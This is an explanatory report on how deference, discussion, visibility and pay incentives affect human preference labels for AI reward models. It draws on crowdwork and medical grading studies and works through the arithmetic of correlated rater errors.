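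The effort of disagreeing also matters. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People rejected fewer figures when they had to type in the right one after each rejection. Their overall accuracy didn't fall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. People who viewed AI favourably missed more errors. The experiment suggests that a rater may accept a label simply because accepting it takes less work, but it can't show how people would have done without suggestions, because everybody saw them.

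### From influenced labels to a reward model

None of these experiments trained a reward model on labels that raters had given after seeing a suggestion. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) provides the closest evidence, from a test of whether raters notice when their choices are misreported to them. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and explained their choices. In a fifth of cases, the page asking for an explanation showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and often praised the response they had rejected.

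Wu then reversed some of the labels in a public set of human preferences and trained reward models on the result. Randomly reversing 16% of the labels halved the average gap between a smaller model's scores for preferred and rejected responses. Halving the gap for a larger model took 33%. The models' accuracy at picking the preferred response fell much more slowly, by less than one percentage point with 10% of labels reversed.

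Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if raters split 90/10 between two responses, the score gap is 2.20. Reversing a fifth of the labels at random changes the split to 74/26 and cuts the gap to 1.05, but the same response still scores higher. A test that checks only which response scores higher will therefore miss most of the effect of the reversed labels.

Reversing 30% of the labels nearly destroyed the reward signal when Wu chose the closest pairs, but left it largely intact when Wu chose the clearest ones. Raters probably defer most on close pairs, so a few labels changed out of deference could do more harm than the same number of random mistakes.

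Suggestions also differ from random reversals because they push every rater in the same direction. In the news experiment, people adopted the model's label in 29% of the cases where they had first disagreed with it. If raters of AI responses did the same, a 60/40 split in favour of response A would become 43/57 when the model suggested B, and the reward model would learn to score B higher. If the developer then tested the reward model on comparisons labelled with the same suggestions, it would appear to be right.

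## Discussion after independent labels: crowdworkers and retina specialists

A mammogram reader who sees a colleague's decision too early may follow it, and so may a rater who sees an AI model's suggestion. Raters can still talk to each other after each has given a blind label. The conversation can't erase those labels, and it may correct mistakes that averaging would leave in place. Experiments with crowdworkers provide the strongest evidence for letting raters talk, and developers of medical AI have long used discussion between specialists to produce the labels they trust most.

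### Two minutes with another worker

In *Working in Pairs*, Ho and Yin (2018) recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In a discussion task, two workers first answered the same question separately. They then entered a chat room where each could see the other's answer, and had two minutes to explain why they thought they were right. Afterwards each gave a final answer, which did not have to match the other's.

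Discussion takes longer than working alone, but some people enjoy it more. If one group had only solo tasks and the other only discussions, different kinds of people might have stayed in each group. Ho and Yin therefore gave everyone four solo tasks and two discussion tasks. They varied only the order, which workers did not know in advance.

| Tasks | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First two | Alone | With discussion |
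| Middle two | Alone | Alone |
| Last two | With discussion | Alone |

Comparing the groups on the first two tasks shows whether discussion improves answers. The middle two show whether people work better alone after discussing similar items. The last two were included to give both groups the same amount of work.

Software paired workers as they arrived, so neither partner had authority over the other. Each worker earned 60 cents, plus 10 cents for every correct final answer, with no bonus for agreeing.

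Ho and Yin ran the experiment with three kinds of task. In one, 388 workers, who had a table of the differences between the breeds, decided whether the dog in a photograph was a Siberian husky or a malamute. In another, 382 workers typed car number plates from photographs. In the third, 250 workers transcribed audio clips of about five seconds. For the plates and the audio, the error was the number of characters that needed correcting, divided by the length of the right answer. A worker who misread one character of a seven-character plate would have an error of 14%.

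In all three tasks, people who answered after a discussion made fewer errors than people who worked alone. The differences were statistically significant (p = 0.005 for the plates and p < 0.001 for the other two).

Ho and Yin also compared majority votes on the dog photographs. As they counted more labels for each photograph, the majority's error rate levelled off near 20% when workers had labelled alone and near 10% when they had labelled after discussion.

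### What the conversation added

People who expect to meet a partner may try harder. Workers spent longer on their first answer about a dog when they knew a discussion would follow, averaging 21.4 seconds instead of 16.3. The increases for number plates (from 23.6 to 26.1 seconds) and audio (from 55.9 to 59.9 seconds) were small enough that they could be due to chance.

The extra effort does not explain much of the improvement. Workers who spent longer on the dogs were not significantly more accurate before the discussion. Only the audio transcribers gave significantly better first answers when they expected a partner, and they spent hardly any longer on those answers. In all three tasks, however, the same people's answers improved significantly during the discussion.

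Some of that improvement could have come from taking a second look or seeing the partner's answer rather than from the chat, because no group in the experiment did either without chatting. A second look alone probably contributed little, as it did in the RAND experiments.

The chat logs suggest that the conversations themselves helped. One pair worked out a number plate, with one worker proposing letters and the other zooming in to check. Another pair was puzzled by a word that sounded like "vinning" until one worker noticed that the speaker also pronounced "was" with a v. In both cases, a worker could point to something that the other could see or hear.

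In the conversation about a dog, a worker who had chosen malamute because of the broad face accepted husky after the partner mentioned the ears and the smaller head. This exchange is harder to interpret because the worker may have been persuaded or just polite. Ho and Yin present these conversations as representative but do not report how often workers gave way for each reason.

### Why adding more solo workers did not help

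On about a fifth of the dog photographs, most people working alone chose the wrong breed. Collecting more labels from people working alone only makes the majority vote on those photographs more likely to be wrong.

Suppose only 40% of workers recognise a particular husky and the rest call it a malamute. If a large group of workers label it independently, the majority will almost certainly choose malamute. If the workers form random pairs, both partners will be right in 16% of pairs, both will be wrong in 36%, and they will disagree in 48%. Assume that partners who agree keep their answer, and that the worker who is right persuades the other in four out of five disagreements. The share of correct final answers then rises to 0.16 + 0.48 × 0.8, or 54%, and a large group's majority vote will now be correct.

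If each partner is equally likely to win a disagreement, the share of correct answers stays at 40%. To raise it above 50%, the worker who is right must win at least 71% of disagreements. Discussion therefore improves labels only to the extent that being right makes a person more persuasive. That is plausible when both workers can zoom in on a number plate, but less so in a consensus meeting where one rater is more senior.

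Discussion also takes a lot of time. A pair that uses the full two minutes spends about 280 seconds producing two labels, and people working alone could label the same photograph about 17 times in those 280 seconds. The 17 labels are a better use of that time on an easy photograph, which most people label correctly anyway, but they are nearly useless on one that most people get wrong.

Tang, Ho and Yin (2019), in *Leveraging peer communication to enhance crowdsourcing*, treat the use of discussion as a budgeting problem. They again found that discussion improved work on three types of task, but they also identified two drawbacks. Discussions cost more, and they make the partners' answers more alike, so two labels from a pair contain less information than two independent labels of the same quality. Their method decides during the work whether a discussion is worth paying for, given the budget.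 In their tests, it gave the buyer better value than the alternatives.

Ho and Yin suggest that the buyer could skip the discussion when most workers agree, because the shared answer is probably right. This saves money on easy items but leaves some shared mistakes uncorrected. In the example of the difficult husky, 36% of pairs would agree on the wrong breed and never discuss it.

### No lasting improvement

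Workers who had discussed two items did no better than the others when they later worked alone on similar items. Ho and Yin wondered whether the later items were too different from the discussed ones or whether workers needed an expert to confirm what they had learned, so they ran further experiments. In these, workers judged which of two photographed meals contained more of a nutrient, such as protein.

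| Workers | Later questions on the same topics? | Expert explanation after discussion? | Better alone afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 386 | Yes | No | No |
| 432 | No | Yes | No |
| 334 | Yes | Yes | Yes (p = 0.019) |

The one improvement seems to have come from the experts' explanations rather than the discussion. In a follow-up with 494 workers, Ho and Yin also gave expert explanations to people who had worked alone. They then got 22.7% of the later questions wrong, compared with 27.3% for people who had talked with a partner. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the discussion helped.

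Raters tended to learn narrow lessons from the conversations. A pair might work out that peanut butter has more protein than a banana, which is only partly useful when the next question compares peanut butter with cream cheese. To benefit from discussion, a rating programme would therefore need raters to discuss each difficult item, rather than rely on a few conversations as training. But Ho and Yin tested only two short discussions per person, and colleagues who talk every day might learn more from each other, and might also pick up each other's mistakes.

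### Exchanging arguments without meeting

Workers can also read each other's reasons without talking. For *MicroTalk* (2016), Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues asked crowdworkers to apply tricky rules to decide whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a particular place. Workers had to assume that anyone who held national office in a country had lived there, but could not assume that people live in the city where they work.

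In the full procedure, a worker gave an answer, explained it in writing, then read an argument for the opposite answer and decided whether to switch. The worker was told only that someone disagreed. The system stored the arguments, so the two people never had to be online at the same time.

One sentence mentioned "Bush and his secretary of state" in a discussion of what the United States should do. One worker argued that Bush must be the president because he had a secretary of state, and so under the rules must have lived in the country. Another objected that this Bush might lead some other country.

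Fifty-one workers who did only the first step answered correctly 59% of the time, and 116 workers who went through all three steps did so 71% of the time. But the second group was already right 66% of the time before reading an opposing argument. Having to write an explanation may therefore account for more than half of the 12-point gain, and a programme could ask for explanations without putting raters in contact. Drapeau and colleagues caution that they could not fully separate the effect of writing an explanation from that of reading an opposing argument, or rule out that the groups attracted different workers.

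The arguments in this test came from the most accurate workers in an earlier run. In an early prototype by Drapeau and colleagues, bad arguments led almost as many people away from the right answer as good arguments led towards it. Showing workers arguments for both sides before their first answer did not help them either.

Skilful arguments persuade more people, but the changes they cause are not necessarily more reliable. Workers changed their answer 20% of the time after reading another worker's argument and 46% of the time after reading one by the researchers. The proportion of changes that led to the right answer did not differ significantly. Final accuracy was higher with the researchers' arguments (80% compared with 71%), but that difference could also be chance (p = 0.08). Even when arguments are anonymous, an articulate rater may have more influence than an equally accurate one who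 writes badly.

Drapeau and colleagues got their best results by keeping only workers who wrote explanations in relatively complex language. With this filter and a budget of up to $1.20 per question, the complete system was right 84% of the time, compared with 58% for a simple majority vote and 64% for a statistical method that estimates each worker's reliability.

These figures probably overstate what argument would achieve on ordinary work. The 20 test sentences came from the hardest in a larger set, so voting was bound to do badly. In addition, the correct answer to all 20 was "yes", so anything that made workers more willing to say yes would have raised the scores, whether or not they were reasoning better.

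A live exchange may work better than a single stored argument. In *Cicero* (2019), Chen, Bragg and colleagues let workers argue back and forth in real time. The average worker's accuracy on a similar task rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 in earlier systems of this kind. On a task with many possible answers, based on the word game Codenames, they report that accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. Being able to reply presumably helps, because workers can ask what an argument means or point out that it breaks a rule.

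### When the instructions are the problem

Arguments are less useful for settling who is right when the question is unclear. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) point out in *Revolt* that labelling instructions are often incomplete, so careful workers interpret the same label differently. Screening out poor workers doesn't solve this, and may punish people who did nothing wrong.

In their system, workers vote on an item, explain their votes, and then sort the item into a category after reading other people's explanations. The explanations can also serve as instructions for later workers. Suppose two people disagree about whether a drawing of a cat belongs in a set of cat pictures. Neither has made a mistake, because nobody has decided whether drawings count. If one persuades the other, their labels will match, but the next pair may settle on the opposite rule. The people running the programme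 gain more by seeing the disagreement and changing the instructions.

### How retina specialists correct each other

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors grade this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, on a five-point scale by looking for small signs in photographs. They often disagree, which is a problem for anyone training or testing an AI system on their grades.

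In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning models* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs independently, then discussed every photograph on which they differed until they agreed. The table shows the share of moderate or worse cases in the final consensus that the specialists had identified before the discussion.

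| Grade before discussion | Share of moderate or worse cases identified |
|---|---|
| Individual specialists | 74.4% to 82.1% |
| Majority of the three | 88.1% |
| Consensus after discussion | 100%, by definition |

The majority of three independent grades caught more cases of moderate or worse disease than any one specialist did, but it still missed 11.9% of the cases in the consensus. False positives were rare, as each specialist correctly recognised about 99% of the photographs without such disease.

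The last row of the table gives a reason for caution about the others. Krause and colleagues used the consensus as the correct answer, so they could not detect mistakes in it. If one specialist persuaded the other two that they had missed a lesion when there was none, the two correct initial labels would be counted as errors. If all three missed a lesion, they agreed from the start and never discussed the photograph.

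Still, there are reasons to think the discussions improved the grades. The specialists raised grades more often than they lowered them, as one would expect if a specialist working alone can easily miss signs of disease that are obvious once a colleague points them out. They also learned to recognise specks of dust and flaws in camera lenses, which can look like disease and recur across many photographs.

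The AI system provides a more independent check, because Krause and colleagues trained it mainly on 1.6 million photographs that other people had graded without this kind of discussion. They then tested whether it improved when given sharper images, in which the smallest signs of disease take up more than a single pixel. Their measure, AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for ranking every diseased eye above every healthy one. Sharper images raised the AUC for detecting mild or worse disease by only about 1% when the specialists' majority vote served as the correct answer, but from 0.952 to 0.984 when the consensus was used instead.

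The sharper images brought the AI system closer to the consensus, so the discussions probably uncovered small signs of disease that the majority had missed. However, the developers chose some of the system's settings using 3,737 other photographs with consensus grades, so this check is not fully independent.

Discussion also exposed a problem with the instructions. Some specialists had been using a different rule for macular oedema, swelling near the centre of the retina. They counted fatty deposits up to twice as far from the centre as the standard protocol allowed. The group returned to the standard rule and regraded the affected photographs. If they had only taken a majority vote, the result would have depended on how many of them used each rule.

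### From a meeting to a written thread

Three specialists are hard to bring together in person. *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019) compared in-person meetings with two online procedures. Five panels of three retina specialists each graded the same 499 photographs. One panel met in person. The members of the other four worked online at different times, and two of those panels used a rubric with questions about specific visible features.

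The two online panels without the rubric agreed with the in-person panel at weighted kappas of 0.948 and 0.943, and the two with the rubric at 0.921 and 0.963. Agreement was high in all four cases, and the rubric did not clearly raise or lower it. The rubric did help panels settle disagreements in fewer rounds. Ali and colleagues measured efficiency in rounds, which does not show whether specialists spent less time overall, since a round with a rubric could take longer.

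Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues (2020) describe a remote discussion of this kind in *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment*. Three specialists labelled 499 photographs independently and agreed on 329. For each of the other 170, the specialists took turns reviewing the photograph, explaining their reasoning in a written thread, and changing their labels if they wished, until all three agreed or each had taken five turns.

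When specialists take turns in writing, nobody can talk over a colleague, and everyone has time to look at the photograph again. But a specialist who disagrees with the other two may have to defend the same view five times, or can end the discussion early by giving in. A developer could at least see from the written record when someone changed a label without mentioning anything new in the image.

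The retina panels reached similar grades even though they consisted of different people, so their results depended little on who was in each panel. This is encouraging, since discussion did not produce such agreement between separate grant panels. But many of the photographs were probably easy to grade. In the project by Krause and colleagues, a simple majority of the three specialists already agreed with their later consensus at a weighted kappa of 0.91.

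The results provide little evidence about anonymity. The specialists who met in person could see who was speaking, but Ali and colleagues do not mention in their abstract whether the online specialists knew each other's names. Even if they did not, the online specialists differed from the in-person group in other ways, because they wrote instead of speaking and worked at different times. The comparison therefore would not isolate the effect of hiding names.

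Schaekermann and colleagues also tested the written threads as training material. They asked ten eye-care professionals with less specialised training to label 36 photographs, then showed them their mistakes. Some also read the specialists' discussions of those photographs. On a new set of 36, those who had read the discussions were significantly more accurate than the others for one of four diseases. They also reported understanding the reasons for the correct diagnoses better.

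This result comes from only ten people, but it fits what Ho and Yin found with the photographs of meals. Each new photograph raised the same difficulty as one in the first set, and experts provided the explanations. AI raters trained in a similar way could learn to recognise factual errors, but they could also learn the experts' tastes.

### How far this applies to preference labels

The calculation for the difficult husky assumed a correct label, which preference comparisons often lack. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the shorter of two equally accurate explanations. If raters are paired at random, 48% of pairs will disagree. If those who prefer the shorter version are more articulate and win two-thirds of the arguments, its share of the labels rises from 60% to 68%. A developer might mistake this for a clearer preference, when the increase only reflects who argues better. If each side wins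 half the arguments, the share stays at 60%, but partners who compromised now appear to agree.

Many comparisons of AI responses involve both facts and taste, though. As with feedback on a Delphi panel, discussion is most useful when someone raises a relevant fact (for example, that hot water shrinks wool), because a third person can check it.

Schaekermann (2018) criticised earlier research on discussion between crowdworkers for assuming that every disagreement can be resolved. Schaekermann's thesis, *Human-AI Interaction in the Presence of Ambiguity*, treats discussion partly as a way to find out which cases are ambiguous, using text-labelling tasks that range from fairly objective to more subjective. On this approach, disagreement that remains after a good discussion is a useful result, and a rule requiring raters to agree would discard it.

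Relationships between raters also matter. Ho and Yin's workers met for a few minutes and had nothing to fear from each other, unlike a rater who has to argue with a future reviewer. Online workers may also know each other, so opinions from separate accounts may not be independent. *The Communication Network Within the Crowd* (Yin, Gray and colleagues, 2016) mapped contacts between workers on Mechanical Turk after earlier interviews had shown that many of them communicate and collaborate.

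Like a Delphi panel, Ho and Yin's procedure recorded each person's answer before any contact with others and let people keep their answers afterwards. A rating programme can do the same and store the labels from before and after discussion. It can then use the first labels to estimate how many raters prefer each response, and the discussion to find errors that raters initially missed.

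## Visible co-workers and pay for agreement in crowdwork

Ho and Yin's workers spent longer on their first answer about a dog when they knew a partner was waiting. Raters who are hidden from each other might therefore work less carefully, because they expect no colleague to see their work. Supervisors can still identify careless raters when peers are anonymous, so it is unclear whether visible colleagues add anything. At the UAI conference, reviewers whose names were hidden posted in discussions at least as often as those whose names were visible. There is more evidence from crowdwork, but much of it measures how much people did rather than how well they did it.

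### What changes when workers can see each other

In *Motivating crowds using social facilitation and social transparency*, Huang and Fu (2013) asked workers to label images. Workers who could compare their labels with another worker's produced more labels, and those who also shared demographic information produced more still. The number of labels is a measure of effort, though workers who saw another's labels may have copied some of the extra ones. Extra effort often has some value in image labelling, because a sixth label can add something that the first five left out. A preference comparison needs only one label from each rater, so a rater who wants to impress a colleague can only do more comparisons or think longer about each.

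Huang and Fu conclude in *Don't hide in the crowd!* (2013) that social transparency between workers improves the results of crowdsourcing. In *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing*, Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues (2018) define social transparency as sharing identity, content or actions among workers. They are more cautious about its benefits, saying that workers come to trust each other and develop common standards, which may eventually improve their output. Common standards help if they settle what a label means, but they can also lead a whole team to make the same mistake.

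Workers may share false personal details. In a survey for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), Mechanical Turk workers said they frequently lied on demographic questions. A made-up nationality might still motivate a colleague, but researchers could not learn from it how raters respond to a colleague's real background.

Horton and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Wielding Peer Effects in Online Production*, ran field experiments in an online labour market and found that even brief exposure to highly productive peers raised workers' own output but also made some workers leave. If the people who leave a rating project are slow because they read carefully, the project will get more labels from a less careful group, and a count of finished work would show only the increase.

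Workers may also care more about a task if they know what it is for. Kinnaird, Dabbish and Kiesler (2012) examine openness about the work itself in *Workflow Transparency in a Microtask Marketplace*. A programme can easily combine this openness with peer anonymity by explaining how it will use preference labels without telling raters who their colleagues are or what they chose.

Nguyen, Dabbish and Kiesler (2015) argue in *The Perverse Effects of Social Transparency on Online Advice Taking* that seeing more information about a colleague can also do harm. How people use advice is more relevant to deference than how many labels they produce. A rater who learns that a colleague has a doctorate, or has spent ten minutes on an item, may give that colleague's label more weight than it deserves. The same information could make the rater both work harder and copy more.

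Some payment schemes link workers even more closely by making each person's reward depend on a partner's performance. *Reliable Crowdsourcing for Multi-Class Labeling using Coding Theory* (2013) models such pairs by letting the partners' reliability vary together. Suppose workers are right 70% of the time on average, but in half the pairs both partners are right 90% of the time and in the other half both are right 50% of the time. Two unrelated workers would both be wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of items. Partners would both be wrong on 13%, the average of 1% and 25%, even if they never saw each other's answers. In this model, workers in different pairs are independent, so a programme could avoid the extra shared errors by taking each label for an item from a different pair.

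### Matching colleagues who are out of sight

Raters whose pay depends on agreement can move towards their colleagues' labels without seeing them. In the ESP game, which von Ahn and Dabbish described in 2004, players labelled images and tried to match other people's labels. Rao, Huang and Fu (2013), in *What Will Others Choose?*, connect such games to the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, an answer that people choose without communicating because it seems natural or prominent. For a photograph of a Siberian husky, "dog" is a safer answer than "husky", even for a player who knows the breed.

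*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared social, financial and mixed incentives for Mechanical Turk workers analysing written content. Workers were most accurate when their pay depended on anticipating how fellow workers would answer. Purely social incentives did not bring the same improvement. Accuracy also varied considerably with question difficulty.

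Rao and colleagues found a similar benefit in a task with a single right answer. Workers looked at a photograph taken inside a building and placed a pin on a floor map to show where the camera had been. The researchers told one group that their pay depended on placing the pin close to the true location, and the other that it depended on placing the pin close to the majority of other workers' pins. Neither group saw anyone else's pin. After removing people who gave unusable answers, the researchers had 41 workers in the first group and 43 in the second, each with five photographs.

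The group paid for agreement was consistently more accurate. Thinking about what others would notice may have made these workers examine the map more closely. Rao and colleagues also suggest that the instruction put off people who wanted to click through without trying. However, the researchers removed almost the same share of workers from each group (9 of 50 and 10 of 53), which does not support that explanation, although some people may have left before finishing.

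The fifth photograph showed none of the landmarks on the map. An exit sign in it pointed toward the exit, but many workers thought the sign marked the exit itself. The most popular location was therefore wrong in both groups, and a larger share of the group paid for agreement chose it. That group's pins were also closer together, with an average distance within clusters more than a quarter smaller than in the other group. Someone who judged the answers by agreement would therefore have trusted that group's wrong answer more.

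### How much an honest answer can cost

Suppose a programme pays a rater a 10-cent bonus for making the same choice as a randomly chosen colleague. One rater prefers response B but expects 70% of colleagues to choose A. This rater can expect to earn an average of 7 cents by reporting A and 3 cents by reporting B. The difference is larger if the bonus depends on matching the majority of several colleagues, because a majority is easier to predict than one person.

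| The rater must match | Average bonus for reporting A | Average bonus for reporting B |
|---|---|---|
| One colleague | 7.0 cents | 3.0 cents |
| The majority of three | 7.8 cents | 2.2 cents |
| The majority of nine | 9.0 cents | 1.0 cent |

An honest answer costs this rater 4 cents in the first case and 8 cents in the last. The rater may have learned what colleagues like by reading the guidelines, attending a meeting, or seeing which answers earned a bonus.

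On a factual question, the same incentive can make raters more careful, because checking a claim makes them more likely to match colleagues who also check. Suppose raters who check are right 80% of the time, independently, and raters who don't check guess. If everybody else checks, a rater who also checks will match a colleague on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of items, while a rater who guesses will match on only 50%. The rater who checks therefore earns an extra 1.8 cents per item, which may make the effort worthwhile.

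The benefit disappears if the colleagues stop checking. If they all choose the longer response out of habit, a rater who does the same earns the bonus every time, while one who checks the facts loses it whenever the shorter response is right. Each rater then has a financial reason to keep up the habit, even if everyone knows it produces bad labels.

Raters who report preferences have no correct answer to find. When they are paid for agreement, and everyone knows that 70 of 100 raters prefer A, all 100 earn the most by reporting A. If they all do, the 30 preferences for B disappear from the data. If only 15 of those 30 raters switch to A, the recorded split is 85/15 instead of 70/30. The developer can't recover the true split from these labels.

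Paying raters for agreement distorts the labels of those who know their tastes are in the minority. For example, a rater who finds a cheerful tone irritating may start rewarding it after learning that most colleagues enjoy it. Raters who know nothing about their colleagues' tastes have less reason to misreport their own, because their own taste may be their best clue to what other people like.

A programme could avoid this by asking each rater which response they prefer and what share of colleagues will prefer A. If the bonus depends only on the prediction, the rater in the example can report B, predict 70% for A, and lose nothing. But raters might still be careless about their own preferences, because the bonus would reward only careful predictions.

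### Paying raters to pass hidden tests

Programmes can also tie pay to careful work by hiding test questions with known answers, called golden questions, among the ordinary ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies this method for preference raters. The company pays a base wage and adds a bonus if a rater's answers to the golden questions pass a statistical test.

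In one of their models, a rater either reads a comparison properly or picks a response at random. The chance that the rater gives the expected answer to a golden question is then

P(expected answer) = θq + (1 − θ) / 2

Here θ is the share of comparisons that the rater reads properly, and q is the chance that a careful rater gives the expected answer.

| Careful raters who give the expected answer | Rater reads every comparison | Rater reads half | Rater reads none |
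|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 72.5% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A question that divides careful raters evenly gives no information about effort, and one that splits them 60/40 gives very little. Liu, Cai and colleagues therefore recommend golden questions with nearly certain answers. They also recommend making these questions resemble the rest, so that raters can't save their attention for the tests.

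To find suitable questions, they use an existing reward model to predict how people would choose, and pick the comparisons where its prediction is furthest from 50/50. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model matched the human label more than 90% of the time for the tenth of comparisons it was most certain about. Human experts can then remove doubtful questions.

The researchers tested these questions with 90 workers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and compared the questions with a common survey check, a question containing an instruction such as "Please select the first option". For each type of question, they compared raters who passed every test with raters who failed at least one, measuring both groups' accuracy on the remaining comparisons. The difference was larger with the realistic questions, so they were better at identifying accurate raters.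 The experiment had no group without hidden tests, so it does not show that the tests made anyone more careful. On a preference task, accuracy presumably also means agreement with earlier labels, so a careful rater with unusual tastes would score badly.

Adding golden questions reduces the role of chance in who gets the bonus only slowly, because a rater who is almost certain to pass can save effort until the result becomes uncertain again. If raters' effort were fixed, the role of chance would shrink exponentially as the test grew longer. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that, when raters adjust their effort in this way, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 would therefore reduce the variance by a factor of about 2.4.

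A bonus that rises steadily with measured quality gives raters no pass mark to aim for. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much a company loses because it can't observe raters' effort directly. With a pass-or-fail bonus, this loss shrinks at the slow rate above. With pay proportional to measured quality, it shrinks as 1/n, so going from 25 questions to 100 would cut it to a quarter. Both results come from mathematical models of self-interested raters, not from experiments on pay.

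Workers may dislike all-or-nothing bonuses for other reasons. The Mechanical Turk workers in the survey preferred reliable, reasonable pay to very high but uncertain pay, and were frustrated when their work was rejected without explanation. Hidden tests make explanations awkward, because telling a rater which answer was wrong reveals a test question.

### Learning to predict the answer key

Suppose one comparison in ten is a hidden test, and the senior staff who write the answer key like detailed explanations. Raters who prefer short explanations can't tell which comparisons are tests. Choosing the detailed response improves their test scores and doesn't reduce their pay on the other comparisons, so they earn the most by choosing it every time. Hiding the tests stops raters from relaxing between them, but it also spreads the staff's taste to comparisons the staff never judged.

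The rater can learn this taste from scores and rejected work, without seeing a staff member's label or knowing who wrote the answer key. Keeping raters anonymous to one another therefore does nothing to prevent this.

Test questions with indisputable answers do less harm. If one response gives the wrong boiling point for water, raters who read carefully and raters who try to predict the staff's answer will make the same choice. But if raters realise that only obvious comparisons are tests, they can report their own taste on close ones, or click through them at random without being caught. Adding close comparisons to the answer key would discourage random clicking, but would also penalise raters who honestly disagree with the staff.

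Choosing golden questions with a reward model has a similar drawback. The model learned from earlier raters' labels, so its confident predictions reflect what those raters liked. If they favoured long answers, new raters may earn their bonus by favouring long answers too, and their labels will then seem to confirm the model's predictions.

Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that comparing raters with experts works poorly for preferences, because people can legitimately disagree. They cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. If carelessness alone caused this noise, raters would have picked at random on more than 40% of comparisons, since half of random picks match the careful choice. Honest disagreement probably accounts for some of what researchers call noise.

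Liu, Wang and colleagues propose checking whether raters are consistent with themselves instead. A rater with unusual tastes can pass such a test as easily as anyone else. But honest raters often change their minds. The ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their earlier choice only 68% of the time. Over 30 repeated comparisons, a rater like them would match about 20 earlier choices, and someone choosing at random would match about 15. Chance would typically move either number by two or three, so a programme would sometimes mistake an honest rater for a random one, or the reverse. A rater could also pass without honesty or care, by always picking the longer response or by learning to predict the team leader's choice.

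## What copied and deferential labels do to a reward model

Copying, deference and pay for agreement all make one rater's label depend on another's. Nobody appears to have compared reward models trained with and without such labels, so the best way to judge their effect is to use arithmetic and studies of other errors that raters share.

### Five labels with the information of two

Suppose five raters judge which of two responses gives the correct dose of a drug, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, exactly three are right on 30.9% of items, four on 36.0% and all five on 16.8%. The majority is therefore right 83.7% of the time.

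Suppose the first rater still works alone, but each of the other four copies the first rater's label half the time. Everyone is still right on 70% of items overall. When the first rater is right, each of the others is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. A correct majority needs at least two of those four to be right, which happens with probability 0.988. When the first rater is wrong, each of the others is right with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and a correct majority needs at least three of them, which happens with probability 0.1265. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.7 × 0.988 + 0.3 × 0.1265, or 73.0%.

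Copying also makes the raters agree more often. Two independent raters agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of items. A copier agrees with the first rater on 79%, because half of the copier's labels are copied and 58% of the rest match anyway. Two copiers agree on 68.5%, because both copy the same label a quarter of the time and they agree on 58% of the remaining items. The average over all ten pairs is 73%.

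The correlation between two raters' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the raters always make the same ones. Here it is 0.5 between the first rater and each copier and 0.25 between any two copiers, for an average of 0.35. A formula from survey research turns this average, ρ, into the number of independent raters whose average label would be equally precise:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.35) = 2.1

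The programme has paid five raters but received only about as much information as two independent raters would provide. The majority's accuracy of 73.0% fits this estimate, since it lies between 70% for a single rater and 78.4% for the majority of three independent raters.

| | Independent raters | Four copy the first half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 83.7% | 73.0% |
| Average agreement between two raters | 58% | 73% |
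| All five agree | 17% of items | 42% of items |
| Unanimous labels that are wrong | 1.4% | 12.8% |
| Equivalent number of independent raters | 5 | 2.1 |

A developer who wrongly assumed these raters were independent would infer from their 73% agreement that the majority is right about 97% of the time, when it is actually right 73% of the time.

Adding raters helps less and less. If the average correlation stays at 0.35, the formula never gives more than 1/0.35, or about 2.9, independent raters, however many the programme hires. In a large group, even a weak correlation greatly reduces the number of independent raters to which the group is equivalent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give the example of 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, who are equivalent to about 48 independent raters if the correlation inside each cluster is 0.1. The correlation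 is an assumption, because nobody has directly measured it among preference raters.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven model families as judges. The models labeled how pairs of sentences were related, and the majority of 100 human labels per item served as the answer key. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right on 72% of items, but would have been right on about 94% if they had made the same kinds of errors independently. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

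On a set of preference comparisons with known answers, the nine judges were worth 2.0 independent ones. They answered separately, so they could not copy each other, and comparisons that were hard for all of them explained little of the gap. Human labels did better in Kohli's estimate, with ten worth roughly four to six independent ones. But that estimate treats the people as interchangeable, so it would miss copying between particular colleagues.

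### When every rater sees the earlier labels

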